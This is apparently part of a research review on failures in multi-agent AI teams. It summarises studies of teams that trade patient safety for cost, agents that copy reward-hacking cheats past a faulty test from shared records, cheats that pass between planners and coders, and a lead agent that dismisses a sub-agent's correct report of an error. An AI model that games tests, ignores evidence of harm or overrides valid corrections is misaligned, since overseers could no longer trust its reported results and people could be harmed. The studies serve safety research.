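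A team can also produce a bad result when every agent has done its assigned part. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams behaved less ethically. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five Claude models to look for the cause.

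In the first task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

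In the second task, they built a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles. It was supposed to attract five million views with at most 5% misinformation. This was also impossible. (The safety goal was out of reach even by itself, because only 45 of the articles were genuine and any full list had to include five false ones.)

Each team had a manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager split the job into eight modules and gave one to each coder, so the team formed a parent-child tree of depth 1. The coders couldn't message each other, but all nine agents shared a folder. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' average safety score was than a single agent's.

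| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so the gap on one task is a poor guide to the gap on another. The safety scores mainly show which goal the agents favoured, not how well they programmed, because a program that treats every patient would get full marks for safety. The teams favoured saving money more than the same model did alone.

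### Diffusion of responsibility

In social psychology, diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. To look for something similar in the teams, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. The model had to support each finding with a quotation from the transcript.

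With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents did. Each coder could finish a module without anyone running the whole program. Some agents that saw the harm ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted repairs reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they caused the gap, because the experiment didn't control which runs included testing, and Sonnet knew each program's final score when it labelled the transcripts. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap, and that share wasn't statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis results but a weak one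 for the news results.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. The next table shows how many points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, with the single agent for comparison.

| Change to the team | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

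The group chat's average on sepsis combines a gain of 54 points for Mythos Preview with a small loss for Opus 4.6. Critique was unreliable whether it came from dedicated reviewers, the other coders or the manager, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably help either.

The safety lead was one coder responsible for making the complete program meet the safety goal, with permission to change any file. A reviewer received one module at a time and could only approve it or ask for changes. This difference probably explains much of the result, since the lead had both a reason to run the whole program and the means to repair it. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own modules, though it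 didn't lead to more testing. These different effects may be why the lead and the document worked best together.

The third part of the study used ten consulting jobs, from waste management at a car plant to a request for help in getting around sanctions. Teams had either eleven equal members or twelve members, including a partner who delegated through four managers. The agents exchanged private messages over several rounds, so these teams resemble a call tree less than the coding teams do. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals got lower marks for ethics than a single agent's, but adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised their marks above the single agent's. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps between teams and single agents, and the other models' gaps were smaller.

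In a recursive run, the root has the manager's role. The manager in the coding tasks could run the program but couldn't edit it, whereas the root of an RLM can do both. A workflow script has to start an agent to do either. The sepsis results suggest ending such a script with an agent that tests the combined result and is allowed to correct it.

### A cheat in a shared record

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied groups of peer agents with no parent agent. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, and Vaid preregistered their design and predictions. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written to get past the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents that got past it anyway were cheating,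 which is a form of reward hacking, as is starting extra sub-agents to collect a bonus.

When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' code from the previous round, with code marked as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

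The 94% figure is for GPT-5.6 Luna when it was shown a cheat marked as accepted. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose less, from 17% to 58%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied one kind of cheat up to 85% of the time, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

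Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. One of Vaid's explanations is that even a rejected cheat shows how to pass a test that honest code always fails. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if the record marked it as accepted.

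Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After the first round, which agents had a cheating neighbour depended on what others had already done, so this comparison is less well controlled than the ones with planted records. The overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

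Cheating can also start without a planted example. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which one of 100 agents found a flaw in the scoring system, and others copied the trick from a shared library of successful work.

### Siblings that can't see each other

In many recursive runs, a child never sees its siblings' work, but a cheat can still reach it through the parent. A program that puts one child's accepted code into the next child's prompt creates much the same record as Vaid's, and so does a folder that all the children can read. WebSwarm passes lessons from the first few children to the rest, so it would spread bad lessons as easily as good ones.

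In Vaid's closest test of this, one agent solved a problem and wrote notes, which a fresh agent then used on a different problem. Of the fresh agents, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it hadn't, a difference small enough that it could be chance. When the same agent continued in one conversation, the figures were 70% and 32%. Starting a new context seems to protect against the effect, although notes containing a cheat for the same problem might be more dangerous.

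Siblings can also start cheating independently if their shared prompt encourages it. Of 68 agents working alone with no example to copy, 30 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. Agents may draw a similar conclusion from a script that keeps starting agents until the tests pass.

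Vaid suggests but didn't test one defence, in which the parent removes a rejected cheat from everything that later agents read.

### Errors that move up and down

Hu and colleagues tested two connections that call trees have. They trained small models in a setting that rewarded cheating, then had them work with other models. When a cheating model wrote the plans and could revise them, the coders cheated on 2% to 41% of problems, depending on which model wrote the code. With an honest planner, no coder cheated on more than 1% of problems.

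Cheating also passed up to the agent that wrote the final version. This agent read solutions by one cheating model and three honest models, along with their test results. The final version almost never contained the cheat if an honest solution had also passed the tests, but with some models it often did if only the cheat had passed. Separate verifiers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions.

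*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary mistakes in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of which had a manager or orchestrator. The mistake typically entered 18% of the way through a run. In ten runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the real question never reached the agents that answered. In 68 runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. These figures exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence, because runs in which they used it successfully wouldn't be among the failures. Claude did all the annotation, and no human checked it.

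An error can go uncorrected even when a sub-agent reports it. In a security exercise in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), an analyst agent told the lead that the wrong machine had been isolated and named the right one. The lead replied that it couldn't authorize a change and told the analyst to record the disagreement in its own report. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that later errors depend on both whether the sender was right and how the receiving agent responds.

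### Finding the agent at fault

*DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error in a failed run as the step whose correction would have produced the right result. If no single correction would do that, the decisive error is the step whose correction would help most. This definition doesn't always identify one agent. Suppose three copies of a model vote on whether a file is safe, and two are wrong. Correcting either one changes the result, so both errors fit the definition. If all three are wrong, correcting any one of them doesn't change the result, and the cause may be the prompt they share.

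Automated methods for finding the cause of a failure have often blamed the wrong step. Shaokun Zhang and colleagues studied failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in a 2025 paper cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Newer methods use the structure of the run. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) compares each subtask's output with its goal, then looks for the faulty agent within the subtask and the faulty step within that agent's work. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how an early error affects later decisions, then checks whether correcting a suspected step would have prevented the failure.

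A call tree should make this easier, because the harness can record which agent started which, along with every task and returned value. Judging every node takes a lot of compute, as Lyu and colleagues point out for training. In the 3,906-agent tree with a fan-out of 5, a search that starts at the root and follows only the wrong answers would need about 25 judgements instead of 3,906, provided that just one branch is at fault and the judge can recognize a wrong answer.

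The human labels used to test such methods have problems too. Wang and colleagues annotated 88 runs from Zhang's collection and in 37 placed the original mistake at an earlier step than the labels do. They also found 25 runs in which a model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these, the labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator. A log of only the agents' actions would omit the harness step that produced the answer.
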